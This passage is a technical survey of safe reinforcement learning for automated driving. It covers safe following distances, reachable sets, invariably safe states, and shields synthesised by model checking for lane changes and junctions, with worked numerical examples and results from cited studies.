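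The prediction is an average, so the rule, like any limit on expected cost, can permit an action that sometimes exceeds the limit. If traffic leads to one lane change half the time and three the other half, the prediction is two and the rule permits the action.

Kalweit and colleagues also offer a convergence theorem for policy iteration with multi-step rules. Policy iteration uses known transition probabilities and alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it in every state. In round k, it computes the safe action set under the current policy πₖ, then picks the best action from that set to form πₖ₊₁. According to the theorem, this leads to the best deterministic policy that obeys the constraints.

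The safe set changes with the policy, which is a problem because an action can be safe if the car follows πₖ afterwards and unsafe if it follows πₖ₊₁. An example with two decisions can test whether this matters. Suppose the rule allows one lane change across the two decisions. Changing lane at the first decision gives a reward of 3, changing at the second gives 1, and keeping the lane gives 0. The best policy that obeys the rule changes lane at the first decision and keeps the lane at the second, for a return of 3. Policy iteration that starts with a policy of never changing lane proceeds as follows.

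| Round | Policy | Lane changes | Return | Permitted next at decision one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | keep, keep | 0 | 0 | keep or change |
| 1 | change, change | 2 | 4 | keep |
| 2 | keep, change | 1 | 1 | keep |
| 3 | keep, change | 1 | 1 | keep |

In round 0, the method judges each lane change safe by itself because the current policy makes no other. In round 1, the policy makes both changes and breaks the rule. From then on, the method forbids a change at decision one because it predicts another at decision two. It continues to allow the change at decision two, where the prediction counts only lane changes from that point on and never exceeds one. The method settles on a return of 1, although a return of 3 was available.

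The theorem therefore fails as stated for rules whose safe set depends on the policy. To show that each round is at least as good as the last, the proof must establish that the current policy's actions lie in the safe set computed under that same policy, but it establishes only that they lie in the set computed under the previous policy. In round 1, the proof's opening inequality would require 4 ≤ 1. This gap does not arise for single-step rules, provided the starting policy obeys them, because the safe set is then the same in every round.

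Adding memory to the state can turn some multi-step rules into single-step ones. For the ten-second rule, the state would record whether each of the last four decisions was a lane change, and the check would allow another only if at most one of them was. No five consecutive decisions could then contain more than two lane changes, regardless of traffic. In the two-decision problem, a change at decision one would remove the option of changing at decision two. The constrained Q-update would then score changing immediately at 3 and waiting at 1, and would find the best policy. The memory would add four inputs to the network, or require up to sixteen times as many rows in a table.

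## Proofs that a permitted manoeuvre stays safe

The constrained Q-update optimises behaviour within a given set of safe actions. When the rule concerns collisions, the designer still has to show that the actions in the set are safe, without knowing what other drivers will do next. For a lane change, the designer must prove that the ego vehicle will not hit anyone during the manoeuvre, whatever other drivers do within stated limits, and that it will end in a state from which it can keep avoiding collisions. The second requirement is easy to overlook because a car can drive for several seconds without a collision and already be too fast and too close to stop in time.

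### The safe following distance

The proofs start from two vehicles in one lane. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, requires a driver to keep enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes hard. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, 2016) points out that the treaty does not define that distance, which follows from the vehicles' stopping distances.

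Let the front vehicle travel at speed v_l and the following one at v_f, and let both brake at a rate of at most a. If the front vehicle brakes at once, it stops after v_l²/(2a). The follower first keeps its speed for the reaction time δ, covering v_f·δ, and then needs v_f²/(2a) to stop. It stops short of the front vehicle if the gap is larger than

d_safe = v_f·δ + (v_f² − v_l²)/(2a)

or larger than zero if this number is negative. For a car at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s, with a one-second reaction and braking at 8 m/s², the distance is

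30 × 1 + (900 − 625)/16 = 30 + 17.2 = 47.2 m

Nearly two thirds of that distance comes from the reaction time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) uses a reaction time of 0.32 s and braking at 11.5 m/s², which would give only 21.6 m for the same two cars. Rizaldi and colleagues assume 7.84 m/s² for cars and 6.86 m/s² for lorries, based on tyre friction values used in crash reconstruction. If both cars could brake only at 7.84 m/s², the 21.6 m would be too short by more than 5 m. The formula is valid for all these values, so the designer cannot use the proof to decide which are right.

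### When the formula fails

If the two vehicles have different braking limits, each stopping distance needs its own:

d = v_f·δ + v_f²/(2a_f) − v_l²/(2a_l)

This still compares only the vehicles' stopping positions. If the follower brakes harder than the vehicle in front, the two can collide while both are still moving.

The formula can give too small a gap because the vehicles can collide before they stop. Suppose a car at 30 m/s is 5 m behind a lorry at 25 m/s, and both start braking at the same moment, the car at 8 m/s² and the lorry at 6 m/s². Their stopping distances are 56.3 m and 52.1 m, so the formula gives a minimum gap of 4.2 m, which would leave the car 0.8 m to spare. The vehicles collide after 1.4 s, when the gap between them, 5 − 5t + t² after t seconds, reaches zero. To avoid a collision, the initial gap must exceed (30 − 25)²/(2 × 2) = 6.25 m.

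Rizaldi and colleagues divide the problem, for zero reaction time, into three cases:

- The follower can stop before it reaches the front vehicle's present position. No collision is possible, even if the front vehicle stops dead.
- The follower's stopping point lies level with or beyond the front vehicle's. A collision is certain if both brake fully.
- The follower's stopping point lies between the front vehicle's present position and its stopping point. If the follower is faster, brakes harder and stops sooner, the gap must exceed (v_f − v_l)²/(2(a_f − a_l)). Otherwise there is no collision.

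They proved in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, that a test built on these cases reports a safe distance exactly when no collision would follow.

A reaction time can change which case applies. If the car in the example reacts after one second, the lorry has already slowed to 19 m/s and will stop first. The required gap then depends on the stopping points again, and is 34.2 m. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) gives the cases with the reaction time included.

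### Four neighbours

During a lane change the ego vehicle has up to four relevant neighbours, one ahead and one behind in each lane. The same formula covers them all, with the ego vehicle as the follower of the cars ahead and as the front vehicle for the cars behind. For an ego vehicle at 30 m/s, with a one-second reaction and braking at 8 m/s² for everyone, some typical speeds give these distances:

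| Neighbour | Its speed | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead, current lane | 25 m/s | 47.2 m |
| Behind, current lane | 30 m/s | 30.0 m |
| Ahead, target lane | 32 m/s | 22.3 m |
| Behind, target lane | 35 m/s | 55.3 m |

A five-metre car therefore needs a gap of 82.6 m in the target lane. The distances must also hold throughout the manoeuvre. If the lane change takes two seconds and no car changes speed, the car behind in the target lane gets 10 m closer, so it must start at least 65.3 m away.

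Yan and colleagues check the car in front while the ego vehicle keeps its lane, and all four neighbours while it changes lane. They then use a table to determine which actions the results permit. They allow a lane change whenever both distances in the target lane are safe, even if the car ahead in the current lane is too close, because changing lanes may be the way to avoid that car.

### Reachable sets

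A safe distance accounts for one possible future, in which the front vehicle brakes and everyone stays in lane. A reachable set accounts for many, because it contains every position and speed that a vehicle could have at a future time under stated assumptions, such as a limit on acceleration. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) applied this idea to automated cars. A plan is safe, within the modelled behaviour, if the space the ego vehicle will occupy never overlaps the space that others could occupy at the same moment.

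Suppose another car is travelling at 25 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s². After t seconds it has covered between 25t − 4t² and 25t + 4t² metres:

| Time | Least distance | Greatest distance | Length of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 21 m | 29 m | 8 m |
| 2 s | 34 m | 66 m | 32 m |
| 3 s | 39 m | 111 m | 72 m |

The set grows with the square of time, and this example leaves out sideways movement. A program that predicted ten seconds ahead this way would mark most of the road as possibly occupied.

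Exact reachable sets generally cannot be computed for realistic vehicle models, so programs compute larger sets that contain them. The only mistake this extra size can cause is rejecting a safe action. The sets must also cover whole time intervals, because two cars can collide between two instants at which the program found no overlap.

### States from which the car can stay safe

Because the sets grow so quickly, a check can cover only a few seconds, and it may permit an action that leaves the car unable to stop in time later. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary queue 70 m ahead, and the check tests only whether an action avoids a collision for two seconds. It permits the car to keep its speed, because the car would travel only 60 m in that time. One second later, the queue is 40 m away and the car needs 56 m to stop. The car could have stopped in time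 if it had braked at the first decision.

Pek and Althoff (2018), in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, close this gap with invariably safe sets. A state belongs to such a set if the car can continue from it indefinitely without a collision. They simulate two overtaking manoeuvres on a city street, both collision-free for the full planning horizon of 3.5 s. One ends at 10.3 m/s and the other at 11.1 m/s, 2.7 m further on. Only the slower one ends in the invariably safe set, because after the faster one the car might be unable to stop behind the vehicle ahead.

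The construction works backwards in time. A car standing still in a permitted place behind a stopped vehicle is safe for as long as it stays there. A slightly earlier state is also safe if the car can get from it to that standstill without entering any space that others might occupy. Repeating this step gives safe states at earlier and earlier times.

Computing the largest such set takes too long for a moving car, so Pek and Althoff use a smaller one. It contains states in which the car keeps the safe following distance and can brake, and states in which it keeps an "evasive distance", enough room to swerve into the next lane and have a safe distance there. At high speed, swerving usually needs less room than braking. In the overtaking example, the calculation took less than 0.3 milliseconds. The boundary of the set lay at most 3.1 m from an outer limit computed by a slower method, so the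 approximation gave up no more than 3.1 m of road.

A fail-safe manoeuvre, typically hard braking, connects the next few moments to such a set. The program attaches one to the end of every plan, but the car normally never carries it out. In the example with the queue, keeping speed for one second and then braking would need 30 + 56 = 86 m, so the check would reject that plan. It would permit immediate braking, which needs 56 m.

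### Why a safe action is always left

Krasowski and colleagues require that a check pass action a in state s only if every state that could follow is free of collisions and itself has at least one action that the check would pass. A state with an action that the check would pass is "provably safe".

The rest of the proof is by induction. The car starts in a provably safe state, so it has at least one verified action, and it takes one. Whatever the other drivers do within the assumptions, the next state is also provably safe, so the car again has a verified action. The same reasoning applies at every later decision.

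The remaining action comes from the fail-safe manoeuvre. At each decision the car already has a verified plan, with a manoeuvre for the next step and a fail-safe manoeuvre to follow it. When the step ends, the program looks for a new plan. If it finds none, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the old plan. This manoeuvre is still safe because the program tested it against everything other road users could do, including anything they can do now.

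The induction requires that the first state be provably safe and that the real movements of all vehicles stay inside the predicted sets. A system switched on three metres behind a lorry at full speed therefore has no guarantee. Shields computed from temporal logic use the same induction on a finite model of traffic. If the fail-safe manoeuvre counts as an action, the induction also shows that the Q-network's set of safe actions is never empty, which the convergence proof for the constrained update requires.

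A check that looks two seconds ahead but doesn't require a safe final state breaks the induction at its second step, since the next state may have no verified action. Assuming that staying in lane is always safe also breaks it. Pek and Althoff calculated a case in which the ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s when a car at 13.5 m/s moves into its lane 15 m ahead. Braking alone would need a distance of almost 20 m by the formula above, so staying in lane could end in a collision if the other car brakes hard. The ego vehicle can still avoid a collision by swerving into the left lane, but only if it begins within 0.15 s.

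Kalweit and colleagues, who always permit driving straight on, therefore depend on their low-level controller and on there being enough distance when it takes over. Yan and colleagues' table has a similar gap. When the cars ahead and behind are both too close and the other lane is blocked, its only permitted action is "idle", which holds the current speed. At 30 m/s, 20 m behind a car doing 25 m/s, holding speed leads to a collision in four seconds even if the car ahead never brakes, unless a lower layer intervenes. Such a table can still prevent many collisions, but its last row is a default that has not been proven safe.

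### Set-based prediction for lane changes

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff built the full argument into a learning system for motorways. The learner chooses between changing left, changing right and continuing in its lane. A fourth action, an adaptive cruise control with its own safety proof, is the fail-safe manoeuvre. The learner's input is 16 numbers, mostly the distances and relative speeds of six surrounding vehicles within 150 m.

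Before each choice, the safety layer does the following:

1. It removes actions that make no sense, such as changing left from the leftmost lane.
2. A tool called SPOT predicts all the space that each surrounding vehicle could occupy, given physical limits and traffic rules.
3. A trajectory planner turns each remaining manoeuvre into a path of up to 2.7 s and attaches braking at the maximum rate.
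4. The layer permits the manoeuvre if the path never overlaps the predicted space and ends in an invariably safe state.
5. If no manoeuvre passes, the cruise control takes over.

The final learner used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns action probabilities directly, instead of a DQN. In a comparison without the safety layer, PPO reached its destination in 93.5% of test scenarios and a DQN in 89.7%. PPO also trained in half the time because the available DQN software could not run in parallel. The safety layer only passes a list of permitted actions to the learner, so it would work the same way with a DQN.

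The scenarios came from highD, a set of recordings of German motorways. The researchers removed one recorded car from each scene and gave the agent that car's starting point and destination. They trained an ordinary network and one with a memory of earlier inputs (an LSTM), each with and without the layer. The agents without the layer caused collisions in 0.8% and 1.3% of test scenarios, and those with it caused none. However, the agents with the layer reached the destination less often, in 75.4% and 87.5% of scenarios, compared with 97.1% and 95.0% without it. The collision figures leave out crashes that the agent's car did not cause, such as a recorded car driving into its rear, because recorded cars cannot react.

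The two agents trained with the layer collided in 23% and 27% of scenarios when it was switched off, because they had never experienced the dangers it prevented. Agents trained without the layer caused no collisions when it was switched on after training, and they reached the destination in 87% of scenarios, as often as the better of the two agents trained with it. Adding a filter after training can reduce reward in principle, as the example of the fork showed, but it caused no measurable loss in these short scenes, where there was about one lane change in every five scenes.

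The check made an average training step about 49 times as long (5.46 s instead of 0.112 s). Because the protected agents needed one million steps instead of three million, their training as a whole took only about 16 times as long.

### The same idea at junctions

At a junction, danger comes from the side, so a safe distance within one lane is not enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, extends the safety layer to junctions. The learner, again PPO, combines three lane choices, three directions at the junction and seven accelerations into 63 actions, plus a fail-safe action. It can choose a new action every 0.4 s.

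Each action has to pass two checks. The lane check requires the whole plan to keep a safe braking distance from the vehicles ahead and, for a lane change, from those in the target lane. The junction check finds conflict zones, where the ego vehicle's lane overlaps a lane that another vehicle could use. For every vehicle within 50 m, it computes the earliest time that vehicle could arrive and treats the zone as blocked from then on. The program tries each action with two fail-safe endings, in which the ego vehicle either brakes to a standstill or accelerates fully until it has left the junction and then brakes. A plan passes if the ego vehicle stays out of the zone or clears it before it becomes blocked.

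The tests used recorded traffic from three junctions in Aachen. The table gives the share of test scenarios in which each agent reached its destination, with the share of collisions it caused in brackets.

| Checks in use | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Junction only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
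| Both | 29.9% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.0%) | 28.8% (0.0%) |

Only the two checks together removed all collisions, but the car then failed to arrive in at least seven out of ten scenarios. The lane check alone improved arrivals at two of the three junctions, so the junction check causes most of the drop in arrivals.

Suppose the ego vehicle, which is 5 m long, is stopped 2 m before a conflict zone 4 m long. It has to travel 11 m to clear the zone, which takes 1.66 s if it accelerates at 8 m/s². Another car has stopped 10 m from the zone to give way. If that car suddenly accelerated at the same rate, it could reach the zone in 1.58 s, so the check does not allow the ego vehicle to go. The check does not take right of way into account, and its result stays the same for as long as the other car waits.

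The researchers left out a fourth, more complex junction because the protected car mostly stopped there without information about signs and traffic lights. They also left out pedestrians and cyclists, scenes that began in a state that was not invariably safe, and scenes in which a new vehicle appeared close by during the first planning cycle. These exclusions match the conditions of the proof, so the zero in the last row covers only junction scenes selected to meet those conditions.

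### Legal safety and its assumptions

No car can rule out every collision, since another driver can always hit it from behind. The usual goal is therefore legal safety, the guarantee that the ego vehicle causes no collision as long as others obey stated rules. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) verifies each planned trajectory against this standard and keeps a fallback ready. A more modest goal, passive safety, requires only that the ego vehicle is at rest when a collision happens.

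Legal safety moves much of the burden from the mathematics to the list of assumptions. Koschi and Althoff write theirs out, with default values that a user can change:

- **Movement:** vehicles accelerate and brake at no more than 8 m/s², cyclists at 3.5 m/s² and pedestrians at 1 m/s². Pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s.
- **Conduct:** drivers exceed the speed limit by at most 20%, do not reverse, do not use lanes meant for oncoming traffic near the ego vehicle, and give way where they must. They keep a safe distance when they follow the ego vehicle or merge in front of it.
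- **Road:** the map contains the lanes, speed limits and priorities that apply.
- **Sensors:** the car detects every road user in its field of view and measures position and speed within known error limits.

The ego vehicle also has to react and brake as the calculation assumes. Pek and Althoff take working software and duplicated hardware for granted.

Hidden road users need separate treatment. Koschi and Althoff place imaginary vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at the edge of the visible area and predict them like real ones. If the hidden obstacle could be stationary, the car must be able to stop within the distance it can see. With 33 m of clear view, a one-second reaction time and braking at 8 m/s², this limits its speed to about 16 m/s.

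A guarantee that assumes legal behaviour can fail because real drivers break rules. Koschi and Althoff argue that such a guarantee is still better than none, and that most predictions based on probabilities offer none. Their program also drops or loosens an assumption for any road user seen to violate it. In their test drives, it did this to the acceleration assumption for 6.91% of detected pedestrians. They attribute most violations of all kinds to measurement errors or an incomplete map. But the program can adjust only after it detects a violation, and by then the car may have no safe action left.

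*Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* (Pek, Koschi and colleagues, 2017) marks the parts of a plan where safety depends on other road users behaving as assumed. An overtaking car, for example, has a point of no return, after which it can no longer fall back to a safe state, and a later point at which its safe arrival is guaranteed. The planner tries to shorten the stretch between these two points.

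### How wider assumptions shrink the safe set

A designer can guard against wrong assumptions by widening them, but each widening removes permitted actions. For the car at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s, the distance changes as follows:

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| One-second reaction, both brake at up to 8 m/s² | 47.2 m |
| The car ahead may brake at 10 m/s² | 55.0 m |
| Each measured speed may be wrong by 1 m/s | 55.1 m |
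| The ego vehicle may manage only 5 m/s² | 80.9 m |

A car with a gap of 50 m is in the safe set only on the first line. In the earlier lane-change example, the same speed error raises the gap needed from 82.6 m to 100.4 m.

The effect also appears in traffic data. Rizaldi and colleagues ran their test on 3.9 million observations from an American motorway. With exact arithmetic on the recorded values, 99.74% had a safe distance. When they allowed for an error of 1/128 in the data, they could prove this for 99.05% of the same observations, and with an error of 1/8 for only 90.92%.

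Some of the loss is avoidable. In the lane-change calculation, the 100.4 m gap comes from using a speed of 31 m/s for the ego vehicle when it follows the car ahead and 29 m/s when the car behind follows it. The ego vehicle cannot travel at both speeds at once, so using one speed for both distances reduces the gap to 92.9 m without making it less safe. Rizaldi and colleagues suggest tracking such dependencies between inputs for the same reason.

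Better physical models help in a similar way. Koschi and Althoff compute several reachable sets, each from a different simple model, and keep only the space that all of them contain. This is safe because each set alone contains every permitted movement. One model accounts for limited engine power, so the possible acceleration falls as speed rises above 7 m/s. In the earlier example of a car at 25 m/s, this limit cuts the greatest distance after three seconds from 111 m to 84 m, and the length of the set from 72 m to 45 m.

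Traffic rules can remove even more from the prediction. With sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², a car in the next lane could enter the ego vehicle's lane within about a second. If the prediction allowed that, any car driving alongside could block the road ahead. The rule that a merging driver must leave a safe distance keeps this space free. A right-of-way rule would do the same for the car waiting at the junction, and Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff name traffic rules as one way to raise their low arrival rate. However, the proof then fails if a driver breaks the added rule, whereas the limits set by engine power and tyre grip hold however people drive.

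Other proposals give the car more ways to stay safe. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff suggest a fail-safe planner that can handle more than their two emergency manoeuvres, since an action is permitted only if a verified escape follows it. *Provably-safe Cooperative Driving via Invariably Safe Sets*, by Irani Liu, Pek and Althoff, lets automated vehicles negotiate which of them may use a contested space, so that they need not all plan for each other's worst-case behaviour.

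To judge how wide the physical limits need to be, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff recommend comparing the predicted sets with recorded movements. If a vehicle leaves its predicted set, the limits are too narrow and the proof does not apply to that traffic. If the vehicles never come near the edges, the designer may be able to tighten the limits, although a rarer and more violent movement than those recorded could still occur.

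## Shields and trained policies checked by model checking

A car that relies on reachable sets recalculates them at every decision, while a shield does most of the safety checking at the design stage. The shield is built with model checking, which explores every state that a finite model can reach and determines whether a stated rule can ever fail. A program applies this to a simplified model of traffic, works out which manoeuvres could end in a violation, and stores the results in a table that the car consults while driving.

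### From a rule to a game

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield in four steps.

1. The designer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". "Always keep at least 5 m from the vehicle ahead" becomes G(gap ≥ 5), and "after a lane change, keep the lane for two decisions" becomes G(change → X keep ∧ XX keep).
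2. A program translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine that moves between states as it reads what happens at each step. The distance rule needs one normal state and an error state. The lane-change rule needs three normal states: free to change, two decisions to wait, and one decision to wait. Changing lane during the wait leads to the error state.
3. The designer supplies a second automaton, which is a coarse model of traffic. It lists what can happen after each manoeuvre, without probabilities. It may include events that never occur in reality, but it must not leave out any that do.
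4. The program combines the two automata into a game between the car and the traffic. In each round, the traffic picks the next observation and the car picks a manoeuvre. The car loses if the rule's automaton ever reaches its error state.

The program solves the game backwards. It marks the error states as lost, then repeatedly marks every state from which the traffic can force the car into a lost state, until it finds no more. The remaining states form the winning region. The shield permits a manoeuvre only if it keeps the car in this region however the traffic responds. Every winning state has at least one such manoeuvre, so the car never runs out of permitted actions.

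The method covers only safety rules, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after a finite number of steps. "Reach the exit eventually" is not a safety rule, because no finite delay violates it.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some traffic the model allows, taking that action would create a chance of violation that no later choice could remove. Any needless blocking therefore comes from the coarseness of the model. If real traffic does something the model excludes, the game counts as won by the car, since no strategy can prepare for such events, and the shield's guarantee no longer holds from then on.

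### A two-lane shield by hand

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s in the right lane, behind a lorry whose speed varies between 15 and 20 m/s. The car makes one decision a second, and the gap closes by 5 to 10 m between decisions. The model represents the gap in 5-metre cells, rounded down, so it shrinks by one or two cells each time. The left lane is either free or occupied, and in the model it is never occupied at two decisions in a row. The car can keep its lane or move left. It breaks the rule if it moves into an occupied lane, or if the gap falls to zero cells while it is in the right lane. The example ends once the car has moved left safely.

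The backward calculation takes three steps:

- A gap of zero cells is lost.
- If the left lane is occupied, the car has to keep its lane. With one or two cells, the gap can fall to zero, so these states are lost. With three, at least one cell remains and the left lane will be free at the next decision, so the car can still escape.
- If the left lane is free, moving left always wins. Keeping the lane is safe only if the worst response, two cells fewer and an occupied left lane, still leaves three cells. The car therefore needs at least five.

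| Gap | Left lane free | Left lane occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 cells (5 to 15 m) | Move left | Lost |
| 3–4 cells (15 to 25 m) | Move left | Keep lane |
| 5 cells or more (25 m and above) | Either | Keep lane |

When the gap is 20 m and the left lane is free, the shield blocks keeping the lane. The gap cannot fall below 10 m in the next second, but a collision is possible two decisions ahead if the gap shrinks to 10 m just as another car fills the left lane, and then shrinks to zero.

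The result depends heavily on the assumption about the left lane. If that lane could stay occupied for ever, every state with an occupied left lane would be lost, and the shield would never permit keeping the lane. Adding a manoeuvre can make a shield less restrictive. For example, a braking action that holds the gap constant would make the assumption unnecessary, because the car could wait behind the lorry at any gap of at least one cell. The shield would then permit keeping the lane at gaps of three cells or more.

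The lane-change rule requires memory, because a car that has just moved into the right lane behind the lorry must stay there for two decisions. It may use up four cells of the gap in that time, and three must remain in case the left lane is then occupied, so it needs a gap of seven cells, or 35 m, when it arrives. The table also becomes three times as long, because it needs separate rows for each stage of the wait.

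### Before or after the choice

A pre-emptive shield lists the permitted actions before the learner chooses, which amounts to action masking. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) mentions several possible replacements: a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the permitted action with the highest Q-value. With the last option, a trained Q-network drives exactly as it would with masking.

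Masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of permitted actions, while correction works with any algorithm. Correction even works with a finished policy that was trained without the shield.

With either kind, tabular Q-learning still converges if, as before, the replacement probabilities are constant and the learner has access to the shield's internal state. In the two-lane example, the gap and the status of the left lane are enough for the distance rule. For the lane-change rule, the learner also needs the number of decisions it still has to wait.

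Alshiekh and colleagues tested a DQN that drives a car clockwise around a block in a world of 480 × 480 pixels. Each step moves the car 3 pixels and turns it by at most 7.5 degrees. The network receives the car's position and heading and picks one of eight headings. The shield's only input is the side on which a wall is less than 60 pixels away. This coarse input is enough here because a right-angle turn brings the car only about 23 pixels closer to the wall. The shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The experiment included no other vehicles, so it shows that a shield can work with a DQN but not how well the shield would work in traffic.

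### Shields that accept some risk

If the traffic model allows any driver to swerve at any time, a strict shield may block almost everything. A probabilistic shield uses a model that gives each event a probability, and it permits actions whose risk is low enough:

risk(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · risk_min(s′)

Here risk_min(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any later behaviour can achieve from state s′. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield usually permits only the least risky action.

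Pranger and Könighofer's tool TempestPy connects the shield-synthesis program Tempest to common reinforcement learning software. The user supplies a model, a property such as "the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps", and a threshold such as 0.05. The tool calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training. It can also treat other road users as opponents who always act to maximise the risk, instead of assigning probabilities to their behaviour. The user still has to write a function that matches each observation from the simulator to a state of the model, and a mistake in that function would make the shield use the risks for the wrong state.

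The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the total risk of a trip can exceed it. Suppose a trip includes three merges. At the first two, the car can wait for a large gap at no risk or take a small gap with a 10% chance of a violation. At the third, it has to take the small gap. With a threshold of 20%, the shield calculates the risk of taking the small gap at the first merge as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, assuming that the car waits at the second, and permits it. At the second merge, it gets 19% again and permits the small gap there too. A car that takes all three small gaps has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. A threshold of zero avoids this problem, because every action the shield permits is then free of risk.

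Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both enforce a risk limit between 0 and 1 in every model and leave alone every policy that already meets the limit. For example, a trip might lead with equal probability to a merge or a junction, each with a shortcut that carries a 2% risk, while the limit for the whole trip is 1%. A policy that takes the shortcut at only one of the two places has a total risk of 1%, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it at both has a risk of 2%. When the car reaches the merge, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at the junction. Permitting both shortcuts therefore allows a policy to break the limit, and blocking either one interferes with an acceptable policy.

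Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that choose one combination of risky actions and block anything that would push the total risk over the limit. They tested the shields on grid worlds and a power-management problem, but not on driving. In a drone-delivery task with a risk limit of 20%, a strict shield permitted 21% of the choices of an agent that disregarded safety. A shield built from logs of the agent's behaviour permitted 66% and kept the risk at 20%. A shield that only limited the risk added by each decision permitted every choice, and the risk was 24%. In the power-management problem, the risk with this last type of shield was 47.9%, against a limit of 1%.

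### When the probabilities are estimates

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of the unseen branch by giving the car a risk budget. With every action, the learner declares how it will divide the remaining budget among the possible next states. In the example with the shortcuts, it could declare 2% for the merge and nothing for the junction, which averages 1%. The shield then permits the shortcut only at the merge. In the example with three merges, a car that starts with 20% and takes the first small gap has 11.1% left, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2. The second small gap would need 19%, so the shield blocks it.

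This division is a continuous choice, so it does not suit a Q-network, which picks from a short list of actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues train with PPO and use a heuristic to choose the division.

The researchers mainly study models whose probabilities are estimated from data. Suppose a designer observes 100 lane changes in some situation and no other driver cuts in. The estimated probability of a cut-in is zero, and a shield that used this estimate would ignore the danger. The researchers therefore use a confidence interval. At 95% confidence its upper end is 3.6%, and the shield has to be safe for every probability up to that value. If the model has 1,000 such probabilities and the designer wants 95% confidence in all of them together, the upper end rises to about 10%. With 10,000 observations for each probability instead of 100, it would fall to about 0.1%.

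In tests on media streaming and two kinds of grid game, shields built on single estimates often broke the limit when data were scarce. The robust shields kept to it but earned less reward, and with very few samples the program could not construct one at all. The researchers measured safety over only 15 episodes at a time, so the proof is better evidence than the measured rates. The proof also depends on where the samples come from. Sampling every action in every state means trying dangerous ones, so a designer of driving software would have to collect the samples in a simulator, and the intervals would then describe the simulator's drivers rather than real ones.

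### Actions that last several steps

A lane change takes several seconds, and an action that looks safe at each moment can be risky as a whole. If each of 20 steps is safe with probability 0.99, all 20 are safe with probability 0.82. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate this combined probability for actions such as "drive to the next intersection". The network learns from observed steps, much as a Q-network learns returns, so it needs no model of traffic.

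The shield multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each action by the estimated probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to sum to 1. It does not block actions, so the policy can still choose dangerous ones. For example, suppose a policy chooses an action with a 0.1 estimated probability of being safe 80% of the time, and one with a 0.9 estimated probability 20% of the time. After reweighting, it still chooses the more dangerous action 31% of the time.

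Ascari and colleagues tested the method in a simulated city grid where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On one map, the car repeats its previous move with probability 0.3, so braking in the last cell before a pedestrian may be too late. Because it looks further ahead, the method caused 75% fewer violations on this map than a shield that looks one step ahead, and 98% fewer when the researchers trained the safety estimate beforehand. However, the method lacks the formal guarantee because its safety estimate is learned.

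### Highway shields with a 20-metre rule

In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) computed shields for the highway-env simulator. The shields' safety rule requires a distance of 20 m from other vehicles, with a risk threshold of zero and no time limit. The car can change lanes to the left or right or do nothing, and in two of the four versions it can also accelerate and brake. They trained the agent using PPO with action masking.

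A table with thousands of rows does not show why the shield blocked an action, so the researchers also turned each shield into decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. They tried a single tree for the whole shield and a pair of smaller trees. In the pair, an overview tree groups situations by danger, and a detail tree gives the permitted actions for the current group.

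| Version | Table entries | Time to compute | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in overview tree | Average nodes in detail tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 0.1 s | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 0.7 s | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | under 2.7 s | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 50 s | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

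(For the last version, the paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes: just under 70 nodes for the overview tree and 36 for the average detail tree.)

In the simplest version, the overview tree mainly tests how much distance remains before the car has to act. The detail tree then only tests which lane the car is in. If the car is in the left lane beside the slower vehicle, it may not move right, and if it is in the right lane, it has to move left.

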